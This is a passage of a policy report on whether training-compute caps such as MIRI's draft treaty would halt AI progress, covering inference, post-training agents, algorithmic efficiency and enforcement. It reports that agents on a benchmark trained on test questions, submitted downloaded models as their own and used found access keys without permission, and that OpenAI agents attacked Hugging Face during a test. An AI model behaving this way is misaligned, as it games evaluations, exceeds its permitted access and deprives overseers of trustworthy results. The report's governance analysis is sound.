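The loop uses compute both to generate answers and to update the weights. Suppose a model with N active parameters makes k attempts at each problem, each attempt takes T tokens, and the developer trains once on one good answer. For each problem, the two costs are roughly:

generation = 2 × N × k × T

weight updates = 6 × N × T

Generation therefore takes k/3 times as much compute as the updates. With 100 attempts per problem, about 97% of the compute goes into generation.

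The table applies this to DeepSeek-V3, with 100,000 problems, 100 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. The second column assumes as many rounds as AlphaGo Zero had, only to give a sense of scale.

| What the rule counts | One round | 1,160 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 2.2×10^20 FLOP | 2.6×10^23 FLOP |
| Weight updates and generation | 7.6×10^21 FLOP | 8.8×10^24 FLOP |

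A cap on pretraining alone would count none of this. The European Commission's method would count both parts if the developer kept the generated data private, and it would include the answers the developer threw away. Ord likewise reads the EU's AI Act as counting inference used during training. An outside firm working on V3 would pass the Commission's one-third test after about 130 rounds.

MIRI's draft treaty leaves unclear whether compute used for generation counts toward its thresholds. A single round of this size would stay below 10^22 FLOP either way, so the developer would not need permission. A developer could run hundreds of such rounds without reaching the post-training limit, because the draft doesn't add their compute together.

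The draft's limit on chips would slow a secret version of the loop much more. At a tenth of peak speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about 54 days to generate the answers for one round. At that rate, 1,160 rounds would take about 170 years. Smaller models or fewer attempts would shorten each round, and a developer with good problems might not need many rounds.

### Models as post-training researchers

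A model can also help improve other models by doing a researcher's work, which includes choosing the data, writing the training code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current agents do this. Each agent gets a small base model, one target benchmark, internet access and a single H100 for 10 hours, and has to find its own data and method. The full test combines four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven benchmarks covering maths, science, programming, tool use, writing and health.

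In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 4B at writing Python functions. It searched for a coding dataset, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove examples that matched the test. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the evaluation, and Gemma scored 28.7%. Opus then used the remaining time to train on 30,000 examples. Gemma's final score was 37.3%, up from zero, and Opus's inference cost $4.62.

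Scores have risen quickly since the first results in March 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported newer results in November, including those for TrainExplorer, a system that organises several agents around a model.

| What Rank and colleagues' benchmark compares | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Base models with no examples in the prompt | 7.5% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 9.9% | Rank and colleagues |
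| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 17.1% | Rank and colleagues |
| Base models with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2% | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% | *TrainExplorer* |
| The developers' own post-trained models | 51.1% | Rank and colleagues |

Measuring the agents' gains from the base models' 7.5% overstates them. Base models often fail because they don't follow the required format. On the science test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A few examples in the prompt raise the base models' score to 18.1% without any training. Measured from 18.1%, the best agent in March closed about 15% of the gap to the developers' own models, and the best in November closed about 63%.

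The scores also understate the remaining gap, because an agent trains a separate model for each benchmark, while the developer's version has to handle every kind of task. This helps explain the agents' wins on narrow targets. Rank and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%. But on AIME 2025, the TrainExplorer system averaged 11.4% and the developers' models averaged 29.2%.

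Agents tend to choose a familiar method and then adjust its details. *TrainExplorer* reports that Claude Code switched training strategy in only 9.5% of cases. The TrainExplorer system raised that to 37.5% by giving its agents a library of more than 300 research papers and making them change one part of the training process at a time. With the same GLM-5.2 model, it scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code. The extra ideas came from human researchers, so the result is better evidence that agents can apply published methods than that they can invent new ones.

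OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes a shorter version of the test. This version gives the agent five hours and covers 12 combinations of base model and benchmark. The score is the share of the gap between the base model and the developer's version that the agent closes, with a maximum of 100. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the shorter version themselves on several models. GPT-5.5 scored 53 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 63.

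Gao and colleagues also trained models to be better post-training researchers. They built 281 practice tasks, mostly from datasets in research papers, and recorded stronger models working on them. They then removed runs that cheated, followed poor practice or failed to improve the target model, and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the rest. The larger one, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 13.1% to 30.0% on the full benchmark, slightly above GPT-5.5 in the same set-up.

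That training passed on a skill from stronger models. To improve itself as a researcher, a model would have to learn from its own runs and then use the new skill to improve a model as capable as itself. Even a perfect score on the benchmark wouldn't show that a model can do the second step, because the models being trained are far smaller than the agents training them.

Checking is a problem here too, because the agents look for easy ways to raise the score. Rank and colleagues caught some training on the test questions or downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Others found access keys for commercial AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. A language model reviews each run, and any run it flags gets the base model's score. A developer that let agents run its post-training unsupervised would need a similar safeguard, because scores could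 otherwise rise without the models improving.

Regulators would notice very little of this work. Ten hours on one H100 at 30% of its peak speed is about 1.1×10^19 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft. An agent could run hundreds of such experiments to find a better method before its developer had to ask permission for a single larger run.

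## Would capability under a cap rise once or keep growing?

Agents that test post-training methods on small models could keep finding better ones for years, or they could use up the easy improvements within months. The same uncertainty applies to every route that a training-run cap leaves open. A government can set the cap low enough to allow for a one-time gain, but if gains keep coming, any fixed cap will permit more capable systems each year.

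### Gains that run out and gains that recur

Some gains come from fixing something developers had neglected, so they can happen only once. Examples are repairing a scaffold that deletes a model's reasoning and giving a model its first reasoning training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that filtering pretraining data is also a one-time boost. They expect post-training data to keep producing gains for longer, because developers are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning environments and AI systems could help design more.

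Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a fast improvement can stall. If software already uses 50% of a chip's peak speed, better code can at most double the software's speed. One slow component can also hold back the whole process. If two necessary steps use equal compute, reducing one step's compute to zero only halves the total.

Gains recur when something outside the model keeps changing. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and a training-run cap does not stop developers from using those chips for inference. Suppose a developer's inference budget grew at the same rate, and that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute took 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, the upper estimate discussed earlier. The extra inference would then be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about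 2.3 each year, until the model stopped benefiting from longer reasoning or more attempts.

### Falling prices for the same capability

Cheaper inference has the same effect as a larger budget. Published estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely:

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Ruiloba Portilla | Price at a fixed capability | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
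| MIRI | Price per token at a fixed capability | 82 times by weighted average, 37 by median |
| OpenAI, cited by MIRI | Cost of "a given level of intelligence" | 40 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a whole index of benchmarks | 73 times by median |
| A separate price study by Gundlach and others, cited by MIRI | Cost of reaching a benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring cost per token instead of cost per finished task. Newer models often cost less per token but use far more tokens. MIRI compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer, much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model cost about the same per token but used many more tokens, so its answers cost more.

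The estimate also depends on the starting price. OpenAI's o1 was very expensive to run, so prices at its level of capability could fall a long way. Including that level raises Ruiloba Portilla's weighted average price decline from 27 times a year to an absurd 32,000.

Chip improvements and competition between sellers explain some of the decline. In their price study, Gundlach and others looked only at open models to reduce the effect of competition, then divided out the falling price of hardware. They attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

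Most of these figures compare different models, because each new low price usually comes from a newly trained model. If a cap blocked new training, the price of running an existing model would fall only through better chips, better serving software and lower profit margins. The MIRI draft would still allow new models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP, with permission, so cheaper successors to today's models could keep appearing, at least while 10^24 FLOP was enough to match today's models.

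### Progress at fixed training compute

The most direct estimate of progress without larger runs comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then modelled capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

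The constant k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

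e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year in total. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that a little over half of that growth would have continued if training compute had stayed the same.

The estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50, which means an increase of 0.1 to 0.5 capability points a year at fixed compute. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods help equally at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

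MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year instead measures what it calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after a model first reaches it. Later developers have an easier task because they know the goal is possible and can often train on the first model's output. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model beat the older one after 7.5 months with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model used roughly 8×10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's limit.

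Scher, who did the analysis, gave his own estimate as about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic objected that the results varied too widely to be reliable, and that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. The two still made similar forecasts of how little training compute would be needed a year later to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted 1.9×10^23 FLOP and the critic predicted 3×10^23. Both therefore expected that within a year, a model trained well below the draft's limit would match one trained with almost four times the limit.

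Under a cap, catch-up should eventually slow. Small models have been learning from a succession of larger ones, and a cap would stop new, larger ones from being trained. Capped models could approach the best models that existed when the cap took effect, but copying would not take them further.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that training efficiency, including post-training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on the MMLU knowledge test, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. Better data probably explains much of the progress. Some of the apparent progress relies on compute used to train other models. DistilBERT, for example, learned from a larger model and kept 97% of that model's abilities with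 3% of its training compute.

### Do better methods need bigger runs?

If new methods work well only in large training runs, a cap also slows progress in methods. Gundlach and colleagues give the main evidence for this. An earlier study estimated that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested themselves.

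Extrapolating to 2023's larger runs brought their total to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows. The improvements that helped equally at every scale came to only 2.6-fold. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier.

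Much of the progress that seemed to come from new inventions may therefore have come from building larger models, which let developers get more out of two older inventions. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to runs of 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had looked for the same kind of scale dependence in data on existing models and found it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also left out post-training, the part of training that matters most for an existing model under a cap.

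Cunningham and colleagues use a simple equation to show the extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Suppose a cap holds T at 10. Raising A from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. The better algorithms would only pay off if somebody lifted the cap. At T = 20, capability would jump to 400.

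They also answer this argument by suggesting that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to do them. With compute growing every year, developers had little reason to look for the best possible algorithm at 10^24 FLOP. A cap would give them one, so past progress at fixed scale may understate what researchers could achieve if that were the only kind of progress open to them.

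### Would researchers have enough compute for experiments?

Developers already use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on that compute at around $5 billion. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which MIRI's monitoring begins, takes about 9,300 hours on an H100 at 30% of its peak speed, or $18,500 at $2 an hour. The remaining $4.5 billion would pay for over 240,000 such runs. Under a cap on the size of each run, researchers could still run plenty of experiments, and they could also use the chips that would otherwise have trained larger models.

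Researchers under a cap would be short of large experiments. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test and still be the better choice at scale. Under a cap, researchers could not run the larger tests needed to discover this.

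How much this would hurt depends on where the cap is. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a history that ends at about 1.3×10^22 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed every discovery in it. Such a cap would mainly keep developers from finding methods that start to help above 10^24 FLOP, and those would be of little use to anyone obeying it.

Progress also depends on how much effort goes into research. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, research effort and pretraining efficiency both roughly tripled each year. If that effort stopped growing, progress would slow unless AI systems did enough of the research to make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each point on Epoch's Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's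 engineers reported in a survey is accurate, spread over those 16 points it is only 9% per point. A training-run cap by itself does not freeze staff or experimental compute, so this slowdown would happen only if investors or regulators limited those too.

### GPT-5 as a test

The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 may roughly approximate progress under a training-run cap. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model to take less training compute than its predecessor. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so OpenAI made about a year's worth of frontier progress without a larger final run.

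Epoch AI attributes this to how little compute post-training used at first. Until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Tripling post-training compute therefore cost little, and it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind.

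OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments on such a large model, and that competition, especially from Anthropic in coding, put pressure on it to release something.

Three things weaken the comparison as evidence of progress under a cap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop. Its score of 2.65 is for high reasoning effort, which uses more inference compute. A larger model may also generate training data for a smaller one without its compute being counted in the smaller model's total.

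A longer comparison supports the same conclusion as GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. On Ho and colleagues' slope, tripling compute adds 0.18 points. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and o3 scores 2.51, so about four-fifths of the gain must have come from better methods, better data and longer reasoning. Some of that came from the introduction of reasoning training, which can happen only once.

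In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the pattern would end within about a year, once post-training had become too large a share of the budget to keep growing so fast. It said GPT-6 would then probably take more compute to train than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

The pattern had not clearly ended by February 2026, when Epoch AI wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Epoch thought better data was the more likely cause. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the prediction held for GPT-6 Astra, because in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still described data on training compute after 2024 as scarce.

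### Illustration: gpt-oss-120b under the MIRI draft

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train. This example assumes that the MIRI draft takes effect and that developers improve the model by every method the draft still allows. The values below are also assumptions, expressed as compute-equivalent gains.

| Route | One year, low | One year, high | Three years, low | Three years, high |
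|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further post-training, within 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| More inference | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Scaffolds and tools | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Better post-training methods and data | 1.2 | 3 | 1.7 | 27 |
| **All four multiplied** | **3.6** | **450** | **5** | **16,200** |
| **After allowing for overlap** | **2.7** | **49** | **3.2** | **650** |
| Uncapped growth in training compute | 5 | 5 | 125 | 125 |

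The estimated gain from post-training is smaller than Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for reasoning training because gpt-oss-120b already has that training. The estimated gain from scaffolds ranges from none, in line with the comparisons that found little difference, to modest. Both are one-time gains, so neither estimate changes over three years.

The other two routes can keep producing gains. In the low case, the gain from inference levels off at 2. In the high case, it starts at 10 and doubles each year as chips become cheaper and more plentiful. Better methods add a factor of 1.2 a year in the low case and 3 in the high case. The high value is half of Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate, because improvements to pretraining cannot help a base model that already exists.

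The overlap row combines the gains with Lifland and colleagues' formula, with its constant M set to 0.6. For the high case after one year, this gives

10 × 5^0.6 × 3^0.36 × 3^0.216 ≈ 49.

Halfway between the low and high cases on a logarithmic scale, the total gain is about 12-fold after one year and 46-fold after three. Uncapped training compute, growing fivefold a year, would have risen 5-fold and 125-fold over the same periods. Under these assumptions, the routes the cap leaves open more than make up for the lost growth in training compute after one year, but not after three. An uncapped developer could use the same routes, so the capped model would trail at both points.

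The result depends most on how much the gains are assumed to overlap. In the high case after three years, the total is 40 if only the largest gain counts and 16,200 if all the gains multiply fully. The annual gains have the second-largest effect. If they stopped after the first year, the high case would stay at 49 instead of reaching 125.

Developers could also replace the old base model, since the draft lets them apply to train a new one with up to 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used for gpt-oss-120b. If training methods become 1.5 times as efficient each year, a new model could match the old one after about four years. At the sixfold annual rate from Ho and colleagues, this would take 11 months. After three years at that rate, the new model would be equivalent to one trained with the old methods on 44 times the old model's compute, before counting any of the other gains. If developers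 can retrain in this way, the rate of progress at fixed compute matters as much as the overlap between routes.

### The case that the base model remains the main constraint

In the high case, gpt-oss-120b would perform like a model trained with more than 3×10^27 FLOP. No experiment has come close to showing a gain this large for a fixed base model, and several results suggest it is unrealistic. Larger models did better at any given token budget in Ruiloba Portilla's data, and gained more from reinforcement learning in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. If these patterns hold, smaller base models gain less from post-training and inference compute, so a cap would limit those gains as well as the base model itself.

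A small model may also be unable to learn some skills, however long developers train it. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and others, who found a critical size below which a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. Tools might help with missing facts, but would help less with a skill the model never learned.

By Ho and colleagues' figures, a cap would also forgo substantial gains from compute growth. A 125-fold increase in compute is worth about 0.8 points on their scale, nearly the distance from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. With compute held fixed, the same improvement would take a little under three years at their central estimate of 0.3 points a year, and eight years at their low estimate of 0.1.

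The constraint is probably weakest in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to appear first in tasks that computers can check easily, and most of the routes that a cap leaves open also work best on those tasks. Capability under a cap could therefore keep growing for years in those fields, while in work that depends on broad knowledge or judgement it could rise once and then grow more slowly.

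## What else would a halt have to limit?

If capability can keep growing for years under a training-run cap, a government that wants a halt has to limit something else as well. It could restrict research, chips, inference or changes to existing models, and each restriction would block a different source of capability growth. MIRI's draft treaty contains several such limits.

### Post-training and approved methods

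The draft's separate limit on post-training is aimed at published weights, which nobody can take back. It would block the approach that Cursor and Xiaomi took, but still allow the much cheaper one of fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers.

For runs of 10^22 FLOP and above, Scher and colleagues add a list of approved techniques. Inspectors would check the training code against this list before approving a run, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities partway through. This would stop developers from using their permitted compute on a newly invented, more efficient method. An unfamiliar algorithm in the code would also be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Developers would face delays and have to show their code and data to foreign inspectors.

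The list would not apply to smaller runs. Scher and colleagues reply that models trained at around 10^22 FLOP with 2025 algorithms have so far appeared harmless, though they concede that this could change.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and others, would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities. The proposal doesn't use a FLOP limit for modifications, so the rule could cover fine-tuning that uses little compute, but someone would have to judge the effect of each modification before it was made.

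### Research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, although they call this "normally a bad idea". They argue that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so if a treaty limits only compute, progress continues through algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same degree of control, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large every year. If they started at 16 H100s, the threshold would be less than one H100 after three years.

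Sudden advances would give even less warning. By the same estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than present methods.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) partly supports this argument. It catalogues past innovations and counts how many of them developers could still have discovered under caps of different sizes. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But this count weights every innovation equally, and the few that matter most may need the largest experiments, as the University of Chicago team found.

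The draft names four kinds of restricted research:

- training methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would either ban a project or allow it under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. The article refers to training methods, but the drafters' commentary also includes algorithms used in inference. On that reading, the body could ban work on better agent scaffolds, although people could keep using the ones they already had.

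To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They point to nuclear research, which governments have restricted since the 1940s. The ban could raise serious legal problems, since American courts have never settled whether the secrecy rules for nuclear information violate freedom of speech.

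AI agents make the drafters' estimate less reassuring. Agents on PostTrainBench already choose data, write training code and run experiments. Interviewing researchers would reveal little about thousands of agents doing this work, so enforcing a research ban could also require some control over what people ask their models to do.

### Chips

The draft would give governments 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a cluster that large. Companies would keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips were not being used for prohibited training, and the chips would have to stay off if inspectors could not tell.

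This monitoring enforces the limits on training. It is designed to let people keep running existing models, so capabilities could still grow through greater use of inference compute. Two other provisions would slow that growth. The treaty's Executive Council could limit annual chip production to replacements and "modest expansion", and the research ban would slow the development of more efficient chips. The recurring gain from larger inference budgets depends on a growing stock of chips, so a production limit could remove much of it, though the drafters propose the limit to stop countries from stockpiling chips before they leave the treaty.

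Critics could object that an authoritarian government could also use a system for tracking chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse it, but argue that superintelligence built by a private company could put far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They also argue that narrow legal powers and international oversight would reduce the risk of abuse.

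Scher and colleagues also admit that their plan centres on training. They say more invasive measures would be needed to control inference, which governments would have to do if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone or do much of the work of AI development. It is easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check what an existing one is doing. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to pose this problem. Later results on post-training research and simulated network attacks make that judgement less secure, although they don't show that any model is now capable enough.

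### Limits on inference

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limits on running models as well as training them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he suggests a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on all the compute that goes into any model output, and another of 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a system runs. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre equates the lower speed with about 1,000 H100s, so the hard limit on speed corresponds to about 100,000.

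Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four proposals. One of them, by Al Ramiah and others, describes a "pause button" for AI.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Reporting, licensing or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s |
| "Pause button" | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second |
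| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second |

Aguirre's speed limit is far too high to stop the inference gains measured so far. At 10^20 FLOP per second, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could write about 1.4 billion tokens a second. AISI's best results on the simulated network attack used 100 million tokens. To prevent a run of that length from finishing within an hour or so, a regulator would have to set the limit below about 1.6×10^16 FLOP per second, the speed of a 16-chip cluster. Aguirre chose his figure to prevent runaway superintelligence, and he acknowledges that a compute limit would have to be quite low to rule out less extreme but still dangerous systems.

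His limit on total compute wouldn't prevent inference from substituting for training either. In the earlier version of Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP spends 2.9×10^18 FLOP on one greatly amplified answer, which raises the total by 0.0003%. To make the total reflect the answer's quality, a regulator would have to give inference much more weight than training, and the right weight depends on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates ranged from 10 to a million times more inference.

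Aguirre's speed limit deals sensibly with teams of agents because it would apply to a whole system of connected models and software. Splitting a problem among many copies would not give each copy its own allowance. To enforce the limit, he suggests chips that need a new licence after running a set amount of computation. An authority could then switch off a dangerous model by withholding the next licence.

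Such metering would give governments a lot of control over computing. Aguirre concedes that at the national level it resembles nationalisation, and he expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He replies that the system would affect only a few large companies and could report how much computation the chips did without revealing data or models. He also admits that better hardware and algorithms would make the limits harder to maintain, but he thinks the limits would still provide valuable time.

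### A lower cap

A government could set the training cap low enough to allow for later gains, instead of closing each route to them. Suppose it wanted to keep every new model below the performance that 10^25 FLOP of training produces today. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave room for a tenfold gain. The high case in the earlier illustration reached a 650-fold gain after three years, which would require a cap of about 1.5×10^22 FLOP.

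Even then, the margin shrinks as methods improve. At the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the draft's cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about four years just to hold capability steady. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, it would have to fall that far in about two and a half years. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

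*Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk, points out that a low cap would leave most AI development unaffected, since the vast majority uses far less than 10^24 FLOP. This argument is weaker for a cap near 10^22, because that would begin to affect ordinary fine-tuning of large models. A lower cap also does nothing about existing models trained with more compute than it allows.

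The main objection to a low cap is that it is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips inside the system, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible as thresholds fall. Finding hidden chips gets much harder, because a training run can break a lower cap in a smaller facility. A government therefore has to balance a safety margin against later capability gains with confidence that it can detect violations.

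### Repeated testing

Regulators could also test what people can do with a model and tighten the rules when the results change. Testing can reveal a gain from any of these routes, though it closes none of them by itself. *The Inference Gap* describes an "evaluation staleness gap", in which a safety test with a fixed inference budget misses abilities that appear when the model reasons for longer. It proposes that evaluations account for the inference budget. The budget can make a large difference, as in AISI's hacking tests, where a larger token limit let the leading models complete much longer tasks.

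No tester can try every budget and scaffold. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get from a model within a given time, instead of looking for the most the model could ever do. A regulator might run separate tests of what a criminal group with $20,000 could achieve and what a government agency with its own data centre could achieve. After release, developers would watch research papers and agent leaderboards for new techniques, and retest the model when one appeared.

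These tests would miss some gains. A government might combine a model with classified data or specialised equipment that its developer has never seen. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement "asset gain" and suggest that developers work with security agencies on it, though they say it is very hard to estimate.

If a test reveals a dangerous ability a year after an open-weight model is released, the developer cannot take the model back. Repeated testing therefore works best for models that a company can still withdraw, and open-weight models need a wider safety margin before release.

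### Systems, companies, agents and cloud services

Goemans and colleagues argue that governments also need rules for what happens around a model. They propose four levels of control:

| Level | What a rule could require | Gains it could address | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Tests and safeguards for products much more capable than their base model | Scaffolds and tools | Finding the few that matter among a very large number |
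| Companies | Internal review before adding longer reasoning or new scaffolds; perhaps a licence | Inference and scaffolds within one organisation | Misses open models; can favour established firms or become a paperwork exercise |
| Agents | Identities for agents, limits on their access, rules for their communication | Teams of agents | Tests of one model don't reveal how a group will behave |
| Cloud providers | Customer identity checks, automated checks for misuse, alerts for unusual computing patterns | Large inference jobs | Privacy law, cost, and legitimate customers with the same patterns |

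A cloud provider would learn more from several signals together than from any one of them. If an automated check flagged dangerous content and the customer's inference use also jumped, staff might have grounds to inspect selected records. But a verified customer with a legitimate purpose could produce the same pattern.

Critics may call these measures premature, since regulators have few working examples and could spread their effort too thinly. Goemans and colleagues answer that governments should develop the measures before rules for individual models fail. They propose them as additions to those rules, and also recommend protections outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These steps could reduce harm while capability keeps rising, so they would complement a halt but not bring one about.

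Some of the technology needed to limit inference already exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and finds that the technology behind fifteen of them is in commercial use. That rating means only that a major provider runs the underlying technology, which may fall well short of what a regulator needs. A second person rated seven of the twenty, agreed on five, and rated the other two slightly more cautiously.

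Ansari's main reservation is that none of the twenty controls is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model. Ansari's ratings come from commercial providers, so they are weak evidence about open models on private hardware. MIRI's chip monitoring would cover some of that hardware, because owners of larger private clusters would have to declare them.

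Reading a model's reasoning would help inspectors judge what the model was being used for. *The Inference Gap* recommends that companies keep logs of this reasoning for regulated applications. But it warns that some developers hide the reasoning, and that visible reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

### What the laboratories paused in 2026

The pauses of 2026 are some evidence of what developers stop when they think their own systems are unsafe. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI later put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Improving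 our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external hacking evaluations.

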